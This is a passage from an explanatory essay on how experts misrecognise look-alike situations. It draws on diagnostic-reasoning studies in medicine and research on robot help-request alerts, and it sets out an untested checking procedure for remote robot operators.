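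A company with many robots could avoid much of this problem by inserting recorded clips into its operators' ordinary shifts, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms in a screening clinic. Look-alikes would then stay as rare as they are in normal work. Operators would have to agree in advance to occasional test clips without knowing when they would come, and the company would have to make sure nobody neglected a real robot while watching a clip. With about 200 operators, half of them new to the job, showing each one a single look-alike would be enough to detect the difference between 60% and 40%.

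## What reduces misrecognition without giving up fast recognition?

Experts' first readings are usually right, so a remedy that slows every decision could easily do more harm than it prevents. Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly on doctors working through written cases. Some aim to improve the first reading, and others make people more likely to revise it.

### Teaching the cues that separate look-alikes

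The best evidence on improving the first reading comes from Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*. The study tested 91 second-year internal medicine residents at eight teaching hospitals in Brazil. Each resident spent two hours on written cases, either of diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or of ones that cause jaundice. For each case, they compared their diagnosis with the alternatives by listing the findings for and against each one, and any findings they would have expected but did not see. They then picked out the findings that pointed to only one disease and checked their answers against tables filled in by four experts.

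A week later, the residents reviewed a set of cases that included either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all had other causes. Each resident had therefore trained for half of the new cases, and half resembled the disease the resident had just reviewed.

| | After a similar-looking disease | Without one |
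|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 1), trained on these diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy, not trained on them | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Misleading diagnoses out of 3, trained | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Misleading diagnoses out of 3, not trained | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Training raised accuracy by 0.16 after a misleading case (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). Without a misleading case, the gain was only 0.05 and could be due to chance. All the residents did the same exercise on one of two groups of diseases, so general practice at reasoning can't explain the difference.

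The table groups the scores by whether residents had trained on the diseases in question. The paper instead uses "non-immunised" for residents who had trained on the other group of diseases, and reports that they scored 0.17 lower on cases that followed a misleading disease than on the rest. But they had trained for the rest, so that gap combines the effects of bias and training. Comparing only cases that residents had not trained for gives a smaller estimate of the bias effect, 0.12.

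Trained residents still got most of these deliberately difficult cases wrong. Mamede and colleagues doubt that one session would have a lasting effect, and they suspect that experienced physicians would gain less because they already know more of the distinguishing features. They report that courses on cognitive bias in general have made doctors more aware of bias but have largely not reduced their errors.

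Under the exemplar model, contrasting look-alikes should help, while seeing more ordinary cases would not. In the earlier worked example, giving the gripper's width much more weight cut an expert's chance of misreading the rare fault from 98% to 33%, because each remembered hesitation then counted as 0.0025 of a match instead of 0.22. Remembering more hesitations would make the misreading more likely, and without attending more to the width, the expert would need about 450 memories of the rare fault, instead of five, to get the same improvement.

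The equivalent training for robot operators would show them both kinds of pause side by side and have them say what differs. But because attention is limited, a course on gripper width could make operators less sensitive to something else. The training also can't prepare them for a fault that nobody has seen, because someone must first have identified the look-alike.

### Taking a second look

In structured reflection, a doctor makes a similar comparison while diagnosing a case. The doctor gives a first diagnosis, rereads the case, and lists the evidence for and against that diagnosis. They then do the same for some alternatives, rank all the diagnoses, and choose one. In the Rotterdam experiment, this raised the second-year residents' score on look-alikes from 1.55 to 2.03 out of 4, the same score the first-years had before reflecting.

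Mamede, Hautz and colleagues report in *Think Twice* that the full procedure took five to seven minutes per case in earlier studies. They tested a shorter version on 167 physicians who had just taken the Swiss internal medicine exam. The physicians gave a quick first diagnosis and then returned to the case. One group got no further instructions, while the other groups had to list evidence for their diagnosis, evidence against it, or both.

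Average accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26. The second look took 108 seconds on average, on top of 145 seconds for the first diagnosis. The gains did not differ reliably between the groups, so asking for contrary evidence had no clear advantage over asking people to look again. No group spent the same total time on a single, unhurried diagnosis, so part of the gain may have come from the extra time.

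Guided reflection did not improve medical students' diagnostic accuracy. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, asked 186 students for either a first impression or a structured comparison with two or six alternatives. Final accuracy was 47% for first impressions, 42% with two alternatives and 41% with six. Students switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one 30 times and from the right one to a wrong one 40 times.

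The students who reflected listed the right diagnosis about 70% of the time, so they often thought of it and then rejected it. This suggests that naming alternatives is not enough without knowing how to tell them apart. Lambe and colleagues offer another explanation, that novices gain less from instructions to analyse cases carefully because they already do so. If either explanation is right, reflection should help experienced people more than beginners, but none of these studies compared the two groups on the same cases.

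Reasoning aids such as checklists and guided reflection improve diagnostic accuracy slightly on average. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined studies of these aids and found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations, excluding three studies that had trained people with the aid beforehand. An improvement of that size means the average person using an aid would do better than about 58% of people without one.

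### Does slowing down help in itself?

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, give a reason to doubt it. They tried to mislead 117 internal medicine residents with earlier cases, as in the Rotterdam experiment, but the method had no detectable effect. They then compared each resident's right and wrong answers. Residents took an average of 115 seconds when they were right and 129 when they were wrong. Because each resident was compared only with themselves, the difference can't merely reflect better doctors being faster.

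Easy cases are probably quicker to diagnose and easier to get right, which would produce this result even if extra time helped with hard ones. The study is evidence against treating speed as a sign of error, but because nobody told the residents to slow down, it isn't evidence against taking a second look. *Diagnostic Reboot* describes a more direct test, which used the mnemonic "SLOW" to make doctors pause and think and found no difference in accuracy. In *Think Twice*, physicians who spent longer on the first diagnosis were slightly more accurate (r = 0.23), but that correlation compares different people, and the cases were very hard.

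Staal and colleagues also separately analyzed four cases in which the misleading diagnosis was somewhat more common after the earlier case. Residents who gave that diagnosis took 115 seconds on average, the same as for correct answers, while other errors took 136 seconds. This analysis included only 28 residents with such errors, and the difference between the two types of error could be due to chance. If the difference is real, misrecognition takes no longer than correct recognition, so response time would not help detect it.

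Low confidence is a weak warning of misrecognition. Residents were about 12 percentage points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. But residents who were more confident overall were hardly more accurate than the rest, so a rule such as "look again if you are less than 60% sure" would work very differently from person to person.

In an editorial quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Steven Pauker and John Wong objected that the Rotterdam experiment ignored the extra time reflection takes. They argued that doctors have to reflect selectively, and that nobody had shown how to tell when a useful shortcut becomes a harmful bias.

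An invented example shows how much the length of a check matters. Suppose one pause in 200 is a look-alike and a check reveals half of those. If an operator checks every pause for five seconds, each look-alike caught takes about 33 minutes of checking. With five-minute checks, it takes about 33 hours. The short check could be worthwhile wherever a misreading might damage equipment, but the long one would rarely make sense as a routine. Either check would be less worthwhile if it also overturned correct readings.

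### Escaping a first explanation

*No simple fix for fixation errors* (2010) presents experiments on an insight problem, a kind of puzzle that people tend to solve only after dropping their first way of seeing it. It also considers what anaesthetists could learn from the experiments.

Fioratou and Cowley used the "cheap necklace" problem in *Insightful thinking*. In its usual form, people have four chains of three links each and must join them into a necklace for 15 cents. Opening a link costs 2 cents and closing one costs 3. The obvious method, joining the chains end to end, requires opening and closing four links, which costs 20 cents. The solution is to take one chain apart and use its three links to join the other three chains. People were significantly more successful with real links than with pen and paper, but the problem remained difficult.

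The comparison with real emergencies is limited. Someone who has spent 20 cents knows that the first idea failed and needs a new one, but a person who has misread an emergency may think everything is under control.

Anaesthetists often recommend asking someone new to look at the problem. Tewfik, Rivoli and Harbell (2023), in *Recognizing and Combating Cognitive Bias in Anesthesiology*, describe a team that blamed a patient's breathing difficulty on bronchospasm. A colleague who came to help checked the equipment from the breathing tube to the machine, looked in the patient's mouth and found the tube kinked. But she had already heard about the patient's asthma, and other helpers had accepted the team's diagnosis, so her methodical check may have mattered more than her fresh perspective. Newcomers also had mixed success at Three Mile Island, where one missed the leak and another got it stopped.

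Some indirect evidence supports not telling a colleague the first explanation. The review *From Classroom to Clinic* describes a study in which 79 residents confirmed a referring doctor's misleading diagnosis 25.9% of the time, but only 17.6% of the time when they reflected. A suggested diagnosis can evidently mislead people, and reflection removes only part of the effect. The study didn't test whether a colleague who hears no suggestion does better.

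A colleague with the same experience may make the same mistake. In the exemplar model, two operators with similar memories would usually agree on the wrong reading. Someone who has worked with different robots might be more useful, even with less experience overall.

### Limits set in advance

Preset limits, such as a speed above which pilots must abandon a landing, should help against misrecognition because they don't depend on anyone recognising what has gone wrong. However, there is little evidence that such limits change behaviour. Tewfik and colleagues found no published evidence for "stopping rules" in medicine, though these rules determine when a doctor can stop gathering information, not when to drop a plan.

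In aviation, limits on speed and descent may encourage crews to fly more stable approaches. But crews continue with nearly all the approaches that break those limits, so most crews evidently don't treat the limits as a command to stop.

A robot can apply a limit automatically. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed limits with alerts that a robot had learned to give. Under one fixed limit, the robot alerted the operator when it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. Under another, it did so when it had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned system used records of earlier runs to estimate when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help.

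Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking its labels for objects. Each did three ten-minute sessions.

| | No alerts | Fixed limits | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by successful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

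The learned alerts clearly did better than both alternatives on area and workload. The gain in area from fixed limits was small and may be due to chance. Multiplying the averages suggests that the learned system cut unsuccessful alerts from about nine per session to four, and successful ones only from eight to seven.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the alerts with simulated operators modelled on people from the earlier tunnel study. Replacing fixed limits with learned alerts increased the explored area from 190 to 217 m² with simulated novices and from 199 to 232 m² with simulated experts. These operators always responded immediately, so the simulation shows how the quality of their help affects the result, not whether experts or novices are better at recognising a failure. The researchers have not yet tested the alerts with experienced people.

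### Prompts that show a cue or suggest an answer

The operator received an alert when a robot had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. That is the kind of cue that could have revealed the robot's wrong turn in the tunnel simulation, but the alert was only a general request for help. A message such as "no new area for 10 seconds" would show the operator the cue without suggesting a cause.

Which cue the system monitors matters more than how strict the limit is. The arm in the cup example starts moving again after its pause, so an alert for standing still might never go off. Showing the gripper's width beside the width of the requested object would be more useful.

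Prompts that name a cause can themselves mislead operators. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a system that detects failures from a policy's internal activity and uses a language model to explain them. With the policy π0.5 in simulation, the explanation gave the correct failure type for only 33% of the failures the system detected. On a real robot handling cups, it named the right failure in 4 of 10 cases and labeled only one or two of eight successful runs as normal. An operator who trusted these explanations would often start with the wrong idea of what happened.

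A wrong suggestion may not make people less confident. In the eye-tracking experiment *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, residents spent longer on cases with a wrong suggested diagnosis but were just as confident. Asking the Waymo agent a question such as "what are the lights on the bus doing?" might have directed attention to the cue better than a yes-or-no question, but nobody has tested that wording.

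Asking for help more often catches more failures but interrupts more successful runs. *REALM* (2025) reports difficulty finding an uncertainty threshold that reliably detected when a robot needed a person without triggering unnecessary handovers. Each false alarm also gives the operator another memory of a harmless alert, which could make a real one easier to dismiss.

Experience may also affect whether people use the information. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which novices ignored a robot's statements about its own confidence. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI adviser on personal finance decisions. When it gave advice only some of the time, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they got, while those who did not tended to accept less. The advice was always sound,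 so the experiment can't show whether either group would reject bad advice. It also measured self-perceived rather than actual expertise.

The same paper cites a study in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. If robot operators behave similarly, prompts that name a cause would help experts least when their first diagnosis is wrong, and incorrect prompts would harm novices most.

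### A short procedure for a remote operator

The following procedure is inferred from this evidence and has not been tested. It is meant only for moments when the robot requests help or is about to do something the operator can't undo, so that the operator can still respond quickly to routine pauses.

1. **Make the robot safe.** Pause the arm if stopping is harmless. Otherwise, use the safe state agreed for that job.
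2. **Name the reading.** "It is lining up to grasp the cup."
3. **Name one cue that would contradict it.** "The gripper would be open wider than the cup requires."
4. **Check that cue.** Look at the current image or sensor reading instead of relying on memory.
5. **Act.** If the gripper is at the normal width, let the arm continue. If it is too wide, or the camera doesn't show it clearly, treat the cause as unknown. Keep the arm stopped, then take control or show a colleague the video without mentioning the first explanation.

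The third step is the weakest. In *Think Twice*, asking physicians for contrary evidence worked no better than asking them to look again. An operator who has never learned that gripper width matters is also unlikely to name it. Such an operator might confirm that the cup is in its usual place and let the arm continue towards the jar.
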